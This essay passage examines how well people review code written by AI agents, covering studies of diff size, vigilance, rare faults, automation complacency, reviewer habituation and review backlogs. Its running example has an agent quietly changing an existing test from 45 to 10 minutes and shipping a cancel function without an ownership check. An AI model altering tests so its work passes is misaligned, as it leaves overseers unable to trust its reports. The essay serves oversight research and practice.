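Advice on the size of changes long predates coding agents. In 1976, Michael Fagan formalised code inspection at IBM as a structured process that included a meeting. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) recounts that inspections of one IBM system found 38 defects per thousand lines, while unit tests (tests of small pieces of code) found 8. Porter and colleagues later found that the reviewers' expertise best predicted how many defects an inspection would find, and that varying the process made almost no difference.

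The most quoted limit comes from a 2006 study by Smart Bear, a company that sold code-review software. According to MentorCruise's *What Changes in Code Review When AI Writes the First Draft*, Smart Bear studied 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines by 50 developers in one group at Cisco over ten months. It concluded that a review should cover fewer than 200 lines and never more than 400. MentorCruise's claim that this is a measured ceiling that no AI model has moved is too strong. These were ordinary reviews at a single company, and nobody knew how many faults each change contained, so the study couldn't calculate what share of them reviewers caught. A long change full of routine edits may also have fewer faults per line to find. It's believable that reviewers do worse on longer changes, but there's no reason to expect a sudden drop just past 400 lines.

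In a peer-reviewed 2019 experiment by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, reviewers did significantly better on small changes than on long, complex ones, according to *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019). Reviewers with more working memory, which holds information during a task, were better at finding faults spread over several places, but hardly better at finding other faults. This suggests that long changes are harder to review partly because a reviewer has to remember one piece of code while reading another to see such a fault, and a longer diff puts more code between them.

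A file's position in a change also matters. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) gave 106 people a change of five files with 44 to 63 lines each. They planted one fault in the first file and another in the last, then swapped the two files for about half the participants. One fault gave a 10% discount only to customers at levels 3 and 4, although a comment in the code specified levels 2 to 4. The other was a missing statement that made the program charge British customers the wrong shipping rate.

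| | File shown first | File shown last |
|---|---|---|
| Found the discount fault | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Found the shipping fault | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference was significant for the discount fault but not for the shipping fault. On average, participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Nearly three-quarters of participants thought the position of the discount fault had made no difference to them. Even in a change this short, 30 of the 106 participants found neither fault, although the researchers had already excluded people who left no comments and finished in under ten minutes.

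Fregnan and colleagues also found that files shown later in real pull requests on GitHub, a site where developers share and review code, receive fewer comments. Comments measure activity, though, and *Does Order Matter?* (2026) points out that an active review isn't necessarily effective. GitHub lists files alphabetically, so a folder called `tests` usually comes near the end. The theatre's first pull request had 11 files, and the agent had changed 45 minutes to 10 in that folder.

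### Complex code and the AI label

A short change can still be hard to follow. *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Università della Svizzera italiana, tested how a change's complexity and its stated author affect reviewers. In the experiment, 385 developers reviewed a change that included a proposed revision, a small replacement for some of the code that a reviewer can accept or reject with one click. Each participant saw either simple or complex code, with the revision labeled as written by a human or an AI. Some revisions were correct and others weren't, so the researchers could distinguish accepting a bad revision from rejecting a good one.

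Participants accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was complex (p < 0.05). The researchers found no statistical evidence that the label affected these decisions or changed the effect of complexity. This doesn't rule out an effect of labels, and Rahman and colleagues describe two smaller studies in which labels did matter. In one, 37 students accepted pull requests labelled as machine-written slightly less often. In the other, 28 students checked code more thoroughly when they knew that a language model had written it.

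Accepting one revision is also a narrower task than approving an agent's whole pull request, but reviewers do something close to it many times a day when a tool offers a fix beside the code. The result suggests slowing down when the code is hard to follow, whoever wrote it. A reviewer who doesn't understand the code has a strong incentive to click "accept", because otherwise she has to work out the right answer herself.

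### What reviewers say about AI-written code

Reviewers themselves report that authorship matters a great deal. Rahman and colleagues asked the same people matching questions about pull requests written mainly by humans and mainly by AI:

| | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approve mostly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
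| Approve mostly because they have reasoned through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block approval if they can't verify one part in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approve anyway and note the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |

About 61% of respondents said they required more evidence for AI-written changes. They reported using different methods of checking, not more of them. More of them run or inspect the tests (65% against 52%), and more rewrite part of the logic themselves to see whether it comes out the same (21% against 11%). They use tests more for AI-written code but trust them less as a reason to approve it, which makes sense if the same agent wrote both the code and the tests.

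These answers are less reassuring than they look. Respondents increasingly rely on their own reasoning, which suffers when code is long or complex. They also had reason to present themselves as careful. The survey asked about human and AI authors side by side, which invites different answers, and one option offered "stricter scrutiny" for AI code. The researchers acknowledge that stated judgments can differ from behaviour. Thirty-five percent of respondents trusted AI-written changes at least as much as human-written ones.

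Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, drew on what practitioners write in public. They collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads, had a language model label passages in a sample of 3,100, and then built a causal account by hand, with 26 factors and 67 links between them. Three of the links bear on long agent-written diffs:

- Polished code makes reviewers read less closely, so they find fewer faults. One practitioner wrote that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard".
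- Scepticism makes them read more closely, so they find more but take longer. One reviewer reads AI code as if it came from a junior developer "who's super confident, but only moderately competent".
- Code without a recoverable intent slows reviewers down, makes them less effective even when they try hard, and saps their motivation.

In this account, polish itself makes reviewers less sceptical, and seeing an AI give different output from one run to the next makes them sceptical again. That may be why the same tidy diff reassures one reviewer and worries another. The comment that best fits the cancel function comes from someone writing about login code, who said such code "looks correct" to anyone who isn't thinking like an attacker.

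Agarwal and colleagues present this as a theory to test. Early adopters and companies with something to sell write a large share of such posts, and language models may have written some of them. The researchers also told the labelling model to read every passage from a neutral, a critical and an appreciative point of view, so finding both criticism and praise in the results doesn't show how common either is.

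The same paper found that on GitHub, agents' pull requests were merged several times faster than people's and drew less discussion, even per line changed. In 40.1% of them, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had called on the agent, compared with 21.5% for human pull requests. In the survey, however, people said they were stricter with AI-written code. The survey respondents and the GitHub developers may differ, and a developer who watched the agent work may have checked the code before opening the pull request. Agents' pull requests also get more independent review than human ones if the developer who called on the agent counts as a reviewer, but less if she counts as the author. Faster merging and the survey answers are therefore both weak evidence of how carefully people review AI-written code.

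### What the reviewer can do

The most common advice is to split a long change, but the evidence for it is mixed. Di Biase and colleagues had 28 developers and students review changes to a small arcade game. Half received one pull request that mixed a new feature with a refactoring, and the other half received them as two separate pull requests. Those who reviewed the separate pull requests raised fewer false alarms and looked at more of the surrounding code, but they didn't find more defects or understand the purpose of the change better. With 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement. An earlier study by Tao and Kim, with 18 students, found that people did better on split changes in about the same time.

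Reducing false alarms is worthwhile, and an agent can easily split its work into separate pull requests. The most useful split would put any edits to existing tests in a separate pull request. The theatre's change from 45 to 10 would then be one of very few lines on the screen, and the developer would have to decide whether she wanted it.

Tests describe what the code should do, but *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026) reports that reading them first didn't significantly change the quality or number of review comments in a controlled experiment by Spadini and colleagues. Reading tests helps most if the reviewer writes her own list of situations the code should handle before she opens them, then looks for the ones without a test. For the cancel function, "a different customer tries it" belongs on that list. If she starts with the agent's three tests, she may adopt the agent's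 idea of what could go wrong.

She can also ask for evidence that the change works. When part of a human-written change remains uncertain, 45% of the survey's respondents ask for targeted evidence, compared with 29% for AI-written changes, where blocking is more common. Rahman and colleagues leave open which kinds of evidence improve reviewers' decisions. A general request is likely to produce another confident summary, so it is better to name a specific case, such as "Show me a test in which Ben tries to cancel Anna's booking and the site refuses." That test would fail and expose the fault. However, the reviewer must first think of that case, which is the hard part.

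Running the code gives reviewers evidence that the agent didn't select, but it has a similar limitation. In the survey, people ranked it higher among their review activities for AI-written changes than for human-written ones, though on average it still came only fifth of eight. In the experiment on training by human approval, students who could run tests still accepted almost half of the trained model's faulty programs because they ran the wrong tests. The developer should try the new feature as someone it wasn't meant for. With two test accounts, she can log in as Ben, send the request with Anna's booking number and see within a minute or two whether Anna still has her seats.

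Tracing the effects of a change by hand is slow, and tools can help. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which 11 participants reviewed faster and found more bugs with a tool that analysed what a change affected. The group was very small, but checking where else the project uses a changed function takes little effort, and most code editors can show this.

Finally, the reviewer can refuse to read anything above a set size. The Cisco figures and the 2019 experiment in which people did worse on longer changes both support a limit. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 58% of respondents use size to judge how far to trust a change written by an AI, against 45% for one written by a person. With a 400-line limit, the reviewer would have sent back the theatre's first pull request, which had 420 lines, and the agent would have had to divide it. But line count is a crude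 measure of risk, because a limit delays a 600-line change to help pages and lets the 12-line cancel function through.

A rule based on what a change touches would work better there. Practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' sample report that requiring human approval for every change slows work down, while requiring it only for risky changes lets routine ones through quickly. The theatre could count a change as risky if it affects anything that takes money, deletes or cancels something, or acts on a customer's account. Reviewers of risky changes would also get the instruction to look for security problems, which helped most in Braz and colleagues' experiment.

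## Attention over a long session and over months of reviewing

The theatre developer has so far judged one change at a time, but the changes keep coming. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic. Over hours and months, three processes can lower her catch rate, and people tend to call all of them fatigue. She may tire over an afternoon. She may miss a fault because faults are so rare that she no longer expects one, which can happen even on her first morning back from a holiday. Or, after months of good work from the agent, she may give its changes less attention than they need. A break should help with tiredness, but faults will still be rare afterwards and the agent's record will still be good.

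### Two hours watching a clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed them more often the longer they had been on watch. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his experiments, published in 1948, people watched a clock-like pointer move in equal steps and pressed a button when it took a double step. Double steps occurred about 12 times per half-hour, according to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*, and a watch usually lasted two hours.

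*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on the attention of tank crews, reports that detection fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and more slowly after that, a decline known as the vigilance decrement. In many later experiments, the whole decline took place within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. A tired watcher may stop perceiving the difference between a single step and a double one, may perceive it but want more evidence before pressing the button, or may look away for a few seconds. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, describes conflicting results from the early 1960s onward. A 2021 analysis by McCarley and Yamani found evidence for all three explanations. Other researchers applied the same method to a large existing dataset and found that the apparent loss of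 perception was due to lapses. For a code reviewer, the corresponding failures would be not seeing that the cancel function lacks a check, seeing something odd and letting it go, and reading ten lines without taking them in.

The decline may also be smaller in realistic work. According to a 1977 report for the FAA, the American aviation regulator, almost all the evidence came from simple tasks. The report cites a critic who said that close simulations of radar and sonar searches had never produced the rapid early decline, and that performance usually didn't fall at all. In experiments by Adams and colleagues, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed signals throughout. But when Jerison asked people to watch three clocks instead of one, their performance fell from the first signal onward. Complexity can therefore remove the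 decline or make it worse, and nobody has fully explained which to expect.

Attention should decline less in code review than in Mackworth's clock test. A line of code stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on, whereas the clock hand's double step was over in a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction between the X-rays a radiologist examines and the brief signals of vigilance experiments. Reviewers also set their own pace and can take breaks without missing anything. But Mackworth's watchers knew exactly what they were looking for, while a reviewer has to work out what would count as a fault, which may be tiring in a way the clock test wasn't. Watching an agent run live is the form of checking closest to the clock test, because a wrong click goes by in a second.

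### When faults are rare

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in 2005 that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Their participants looked for tools in pictures cluttered with other objects, a simplified version of searching luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

This is the *low-prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible to it too. The difference was even larger in a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of that gap may be because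 players had less practice at recognising the rarest items.

The usual explanation is that rarity changes how much evidence people demand, not how well they see. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, report that an earlier analysis of many experiments reached this conclusion. A simple model from signal detection theory shows how it works. Suppose that each change a reviewer reads leaves her with a certain level of suspicion. Sound changes average 0 on this scale and faulty ones average 2, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. She rejects a change if her suspicion exceeds a threshold *k*. If *p* is the share of changes that are faulty, the threshold that gives her the fewest wrong decisions is

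k = 1 + ½ ln((1 − p) / p).

| Share of changes that are faulty | Best threshold | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |

Her ability to tell good changes from bad is the same in every row. When 1% of changes are faulty, she makes very few mistakes in total, yet she approves nine in ten of the faulty changes. Real people don't adjust this far, as the 30% miss rate in the tools experiment shows. The formula also weights a missed fault and a needless rejection equally. If a missed fault is 99 times as bad, the best threshold at 1% goes back to 1.0. A reviewer of code that handles payments should therefore be much more suspicious than her experience of mostly sound changes would make her.

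In the model, if better agents cut the share of faulty changes from 10% to 1%, the number of faults she approves per 1,000 changes falls from 54 to 9. It would have fallen to about 5 if she had kept her old threshold. The product still ends up with fewer faults, but the reviewer catches a smaller share of the ones the agents make.

Feedback also affects the threshold, sometimes for the worse. Mackworth's watchers did better when they learned how they were doing. In searches for rare targets, however, people who hear after each decision whether they were right often become more reluctant to report a target, because they are nearly always told that nothing was there. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments on road hazards and abnormal blood cells in which rarity raised the threshold only when people received feedback. A developer gets similar feedback each time she merges a change and nothing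 breaks. Exaggerated feedback about misses had the opposite effect in a mammography experiment, making people too ready to report cancer.

Other researchers blame haste or mind wandering for missed rare targets. According to *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), people who seldom see a target answer faster, and many of their misses are hasty responses that they correct when given the chance. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some participants and in half of them for the others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the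 analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. But the researchers measured mind wandering rather than causing it, so something else, such as boredom, may have produced both the wandering and the misses.

Remedies for missing rare targets have been hard to find. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also produced more false alarms. Caruso and colleagues mention another experiment in which forced delays did help. A second reviewer or a slower approve button may therefore help less with rare faults than one would hope.

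These results apply best to permission prompts, which are quick yes-or-no decisions about mostly harmless commands. They apply less well to pull requests, where reviewers often find something to criticise. But serious faults, like the theatre's missing ownership check, may be as rare in pull requests as weapons are in luggage.

### Relaxing because the machine works

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) gave 24 people four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulator. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. Sometimes the system failed to deal with a fault, and the participants had to notice. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were much worse at detecting its failures than people with the varying one. When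 watching the gauges was their only task, people detected failures well with either system.

The gauges were evidently easy enough to read, but people had moved their attention to the jobs that needed them, which is sensible until the automatic system fails. This reduced monitoring of a system that seems to be working is called *automation complacency*. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the later research in 2010 and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They also concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Similarly, Mackworth had found that urging people to be especially attentive to the clock had no effect.

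A developer who supervises three agents while writing code herself is in much the same position as the people in the simulator. She usually reviews a finished change, whereas they had to spot a failure as it happened. But she too has other work that won't get done without her, and while an agent's quality stays steady, she has no reason to look up from that work.

### Reviewing agents' work over one session

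No study has measured how reviewers' catch rate for agents' work changes hour by hour. Turan assumed a fatigue curve for his simulated reviewer and left measuring one in people to future work. Anthropic's testers had a lower catch rate once they had seen 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain this, but so could the fact that people who click quickly without reading reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

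*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct measurement. Thirty-six people each did six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round the agent delivered one correct solution, one with a visible defect that failed the automatic checks, and one with a silent defect that passed them. In a billing task, for example, the silent defect was that the program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

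Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%), the opposite of what fatigue would produce. But they had seen the results of their first three solutions before the second round. One said that learning of a failure made them suspect "a trap in the questions". The experiment was also short, so it can't show what happens after four hours.

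The logs reveal how people missed the other 43 silent defects:

- In 6 tasks, they relied on the automatic checks alone.
- In 23, they made only general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its work.
- In 5, they tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there.
- In 5, they produced output that exposed the defect but didn't recognise it.
- In 4, they recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it.

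About 92% of these people did some extra checking in each round, so a manager who saw only their activity would have thought them diligent. The second round went better because more of the checks were relevant and more people understood what the output meant. In the billing task, charging an amount and then refunding it would have exposed the defect at once, since the balance should then be zero.

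People were poor judges of their own performance. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks in which they missed the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, but only when compared with each person's usual rating.

People may relax quickly after seeing a correct solution. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. This evidence is thin because only six people saw the second sequence. The counts also add up to 13 fixes, while the paper's overall figure for silent defects after a visible one, 40% of 35, implies 14. Participants who had not yet met the round's visible defect fixed 39% of silent defects. If the correct solution had only undone the effect of the visible defect, the rate should have returned to about 39%. It fell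 far below that, which suggests that chance or differences between the tasks played a part. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

### Seven months of agents' pull requests

Yu and colleagues followed reviewers for much longer. They used records of pull requests that coding agents submitted to popular open-source projects in 2025, and selected the 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 of them. These people wrote 11,429 reviews in about seven months. A review on GitHub can approve a change, request changes, or only comment.

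The researchers put each person's reviews in order, divided them into ten equal parts, and pooled each part across all 400 people:

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Comments also fell from 18.6 to 13.5 words per review. In the later half of their reviews, 52% of reviewers approved more often than in the earlier half, 28% approved less often, and 20% didn't change. The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 hours in the later half. Over the same months, the approval rate for human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June.

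Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from good experience that agents deserve more trust. They may have had too much to review and let more through. Or they may have become habituated and stopped looking closely. The results bear on these explanations differently:

| Result | Earned trust | Workload | Habituation |
|---|---|---|---|
| More approvals, fewer requests for changes | Fits | Fits | Fits |
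| Fewer and shorter comments | Fits if there was less to criticise | Fits | Fits |
| Longer wait before review | Doesn't explain it | Fits | Doesn't explain it |
| No clear link between a longer wait and approval | Neutral | Counts against it | Neutral |
| Approval of human-written changes fell | Fits | Counts against it | Fits if people habituate to agents only |
| Approval rose with a reviewer's experience more than with the date | Fits if reviewers learned to use agents better | Neutral | Fits |
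| The same people approved more from three different agents | Fits if all three improved | Fits | Fits |

Workload alone is the weakest explanation. Reviewers with a growing backlog should have let more human-written changes through as well, unless they treated those differently from agent-written ones. Workload does explain the longer wait, but that figure includes the time a pull request spent in the queue. Nobody measured how long reviewers spent reading. Based on the comments, Yu and colleagues suggest that reviewers spent less time actively inspecting code.

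The researchers favor habituation over well-founded trust as the explanation for rising approval rates because reviewers whose rate rose by more than 10 points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those whose rate was stable wrote about as many as before. They argue that someone whose trust had grown for good reasons would approve more but inspect just as deeply. That argument is weaker than it looks, because people mostly comment when they find something to question. If the code had improved, a reviewer who read every line as carefully as before would also have commented less and approved more.

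Another difficulty is that the approval rate is a share of reviews, and a pull request can receive several. Suppose a reviewer comments twice on a change and then approves it, for one approval in three reviews. She then comments once on the next change before approving it, for one approval in two. Her approval rate has risen from 33% to 50%, although she ended up approving both changes.

The comparison with human-written changes rules out a general drift towards leniency. But developers may have given their easy tasks to agents, in which case the changes they still wrote by hand would have been harder and drawn more objections. The data for the last months are also noisy, with only 207 reviews of human-written changes in July.

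The effect of experience is the best evidence that reviewers were not only responding to better models, since models improve over time regardless of how many reviews a person has done. But each reviewer's experience also grows over time, so the two effects are hard to separate, especially when reviewers did a median of 17 reviews. A reviewer who also assigns the agent's tasks may learn which ones it does well. The changes she reviews would then improve with her experience, and she would be right to approve more of them.

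A measure of the quality of the agents' code over time would help to settle this, and Yu and colleagues say that they don't have one. The formula for the approval rate shows how much depends on it. The figures below are invented, and for simplicity they treat every review that isn't an approval as a rejection. All three later situations raise approval from 28% to 42%:

| | Changes that are faulty | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Approved changes that are faulty |
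|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 60% | 90% | 45% | 21% |
| Later, if the agent improved | 29% | 90% | 45% | 7% |
| Later, if the reviewer stopped rejecting sound changes | 60% | 90% | 10% | 14% |
| Later, if the reviewer became careless | 60% | 67% | 45% | 48% |

The same rise in approval could mean that the share of approved changes that are faulty has fallen to a third or more than doubled. To find out which, someone would have to independently check a sample of early and late changes, or track which ones later needed repair.

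### Experienced users who interrupt more

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, so a rise in automatic approval needn't mean that they have stopped supervising. New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%, according to The Decoder. In the Anthropic data republished in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with about 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%.

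Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action beforehand to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and it may be the better strategy when the work is easy to reverse. Part of the rise in automatic approval may also occur because new users haven't yet switched off the default prompts.

The interruptions are weaker evidence of careful supervision than they seem. A user who approves each action can reject a bad one at the prompt. Once she turns the prompts off, she has to interrupt instead, so interruptions should rise even if she notices no more problems. People also interrupt to add a detail they forgot. Users who reach hundreds of sessions liked the tool enough to stay, so they may have differed from the others at the start. Finding out whether they supervise better would require counting the agent's mistakes and how many each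 group stopped.

The Claude Code users also differed from the reviewers Yu and colleagues studied because they could interrupt the agent partway through, while a reviewer usually receives a finished pull request. If reviewers pay less attention because they assume the developer was watching the agent earlier, the project depends on the developer having done so.

### Breaks, rotation and shorter sessions

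Breaks have the most evidence, although all of it comes from studies of people watching displays. In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour break or a telephone call reduced or removed the decline. Shorter interruptions also helped in a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, in which people watched a clock while responding to flashes of light. Those who worked without interruption detected fewer signals and responded more slowly over time, but both effects were much smaller in a group that had a 30-second interruption every five minutes. If mind wandering causes people to miss many rare targets, breaks might reduce those misses too, but Dewis and colleagues didn't test that.

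A break in the middle of a change may make a reviewer forget the code she has already read, a problem that someone monitoring a clock doesn't have. Stopping between pull requests, or between independent parts of a long one, therefore seems safer than stopping every five minutes.

Doing one thing at a time may matter as much as rest. In the 1993 flight simulator study, people became complacent only when they had other tasks, so a developer could review an important change when no other agent is waiting for her. This is an inference that nobody has tested on code review, but it takes little effort to try.

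The case for rotating reviewers rests mostly on argument, not evidence. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose enforced breaks, shifts for long-running tasks, and moving people between tasks or between working with AI and without it. They intend these measures to keep overseers alert and skilled, but don't test them. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too large a share of agents' changes. A newcomer hasn't had months of good experience with the agent to make her less careful, but she also doesn't know the project's unwritten rules, and expertise mattered most in the research on code inspection. If rising approval in open-source projects reflects what people have learned about agents, rotation would lose that knowledge. Keeping the same first reviewer and rotating a second one on risky changes would preserve most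 of it.

Mackworth's watchers did better with shorter working periods, which gives some support for limiting session length but doesn't show when a code reviewer should stop. A 30-minute limit would match the simple vigilance tasks, but the realistic radar simulations often showed no decline. A team could instead choose a limit from its own records. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't get longer when the changes become more complex. In the Python experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 on those in which they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so time per review can't prove that anyone read carefully. But if a reviewer's fifth change of the afternoon takes half as long as her first, with no difference in size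 or risk, that is a better reason to stop than feeling tired. Missing a fault planted on purpose would be a stronger reason.

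## Handling more changes than reviewers can read

If a reviewer stops when she can no longer concentrate, someone still has to decide what to do with the changes she hasn't read, and agents keep adding more. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers each submitted 51% more changes a month than a year earlier, and that the average change had about twice as many significant lines. Each developer was therefore submitting roughly three times as much code. The paper attributes more than 80% of the growth to agents. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

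### One team's arithmetic

Suppose a reviewer needs 5 minutes to work out what a change is for and another minute for every 5 lines. If a team opens *N* changes a day of *L* lines each, and has *R* reviewers with *h* minutes a day, it can read everything only if

N × (5 + L/5) ≤ R × h.

The team in this example is invented, but the growth in its numbers matches that of a real company described below.

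| | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per day | 20 | 62 |
| Lines per change | 35 | 61 |
| Minutes to read one change | 12 | 17.2 |
| Minutes needed per day | 240 | 1,066 |
| Reviewers, at one hour a day each | 4 | 6 |
| Minutes available per day | 240 | 360 |

The team has 1.5 times as much reviewing time as before, but it needs 4.4 times as much. Its six reviewers can properly read 21 changes a day, one more than the previous four could.

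If the reviewers read every change properly, the queue grows by 41 changes a day. After four working weeks, about 820 are waiting, and a new change waits 39 working days for a reviewer. If they look at every change on the day it arrives, each gets 5.8 minutes. They need five of those minutes to work out what the change is for, which leaves 48 seconds to read 61 lines. If they read 21 changes a day and merge the other 41, two-thirds of the changes go into the product unread. To avoid these outcomes, each reviewer would have to spend about three hours a day reviewing, or the team would have to open fewer changes.

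The gap may be narrower than this, because reviewers spend less time on a change to a help page. But the calculation doesn't account for reviewers slowing down in the third hour, which could widen it.

### A company that ordered twice the output

The growth rates come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

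AI use probably explains only part of that. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools with that of coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate is that adoption raised output by a factor of about 1.5. But reviewers had to handle the whole increase, whatever its cause. The company's total volume grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

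| Share of pull requests with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| A review by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

These shares don't show how much work reviewers were doing. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end, so the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but came to approve twice as many without comment. As far as comments can show, people kept up their careful reviewing, and nearly all the additional pull requests were either approved without comment or not reviewed by anyone.

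Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to get from their first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They drew about 9% more human comments, so reviewers weren't simply approving them without checking. An approval without comments doesn't prove carelessness, but Yu and colleagues found that approval rates rose while comments became fewer and shorter, which makes it hard to assume that all of these approvals were careful.

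### Would reverts show the damage?

The number of pull requests per developer doubled, while the share of the company's pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) fell slightly. He and his colleagues also checked whether AI-written changes needed quick repairs. In the 7 or 14 days after merging one, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair.

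It is much weaker evidence that shallow review did no harm. A fault leads to a revert only if somebody notices it, traces it to a particular change, and finds it easier to undo that change than to repair it. The theatre's faults would rarely meet all three conditions. A customer who pays late and loses her seat complains to the box office and gets a refund, and nobody connects her complaint with the clean-up job. When somebody discovers that any customer can cancel any booking, the developer adds the two missing lines, because a revert would take the cancel button away from everyone. The altered test does no visible harm, so it is unlikely to be noticed.

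Even where faults lead to reverts, the revert rate rises only slightly when reviewers miss more faults. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 changes are faulty, and reviewers used to stop 10 of them but now stop none. Twice as many faults now reach customers. If one in ten of those faults ends in a revert, and developers revert another 10 changes per 1,000 for unrelated reasons, the revert rate goes from 11 to 12 per 1,000. A small improvement in the agents' code would hide that increase.

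One figure in the study could be a sign of trouble. By April 2026, AI use had raised the number of bug-fix pull requests per developer by an estimated 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests of all kinds. Agents may have made it easier to clear a backlog of old bugs, or there may have been more new ones. The researchers couldn't tell which because they had no access to the company's bug reports.

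Reverts might also stay flat for a less alarming reason. If reviewers were already missing most serious faults, as the 33 people in Braz and colleagues' experiment did when nobody had mentioned security, then reviewing less does less harm than one would think. We can't tell from the revert rate whether a company's reviewers had been protecting it.

### Agents reviewing agents on GitHub

In open-source projects, people often leave no trace at all. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, which users award to projects they like:

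| Recorded review | Share of agents' pull requests |
|---|---|
| None | 61.4% |
| By other agents only | 22.7% |
| By people and agents | 12.0% |
| By people only | 3.9% |

The top row overstates the neglect because the researchers counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if somebody had read it and approved it silently. The figure also varies between projects. The share of agents' pull requests with no recorded review was 29% in projects where the dataset included human-written pull requests, and 74% in the remaining projects. Some of those may be one-person projects whose owner runs the agent and merges its work, though the data don't show this.

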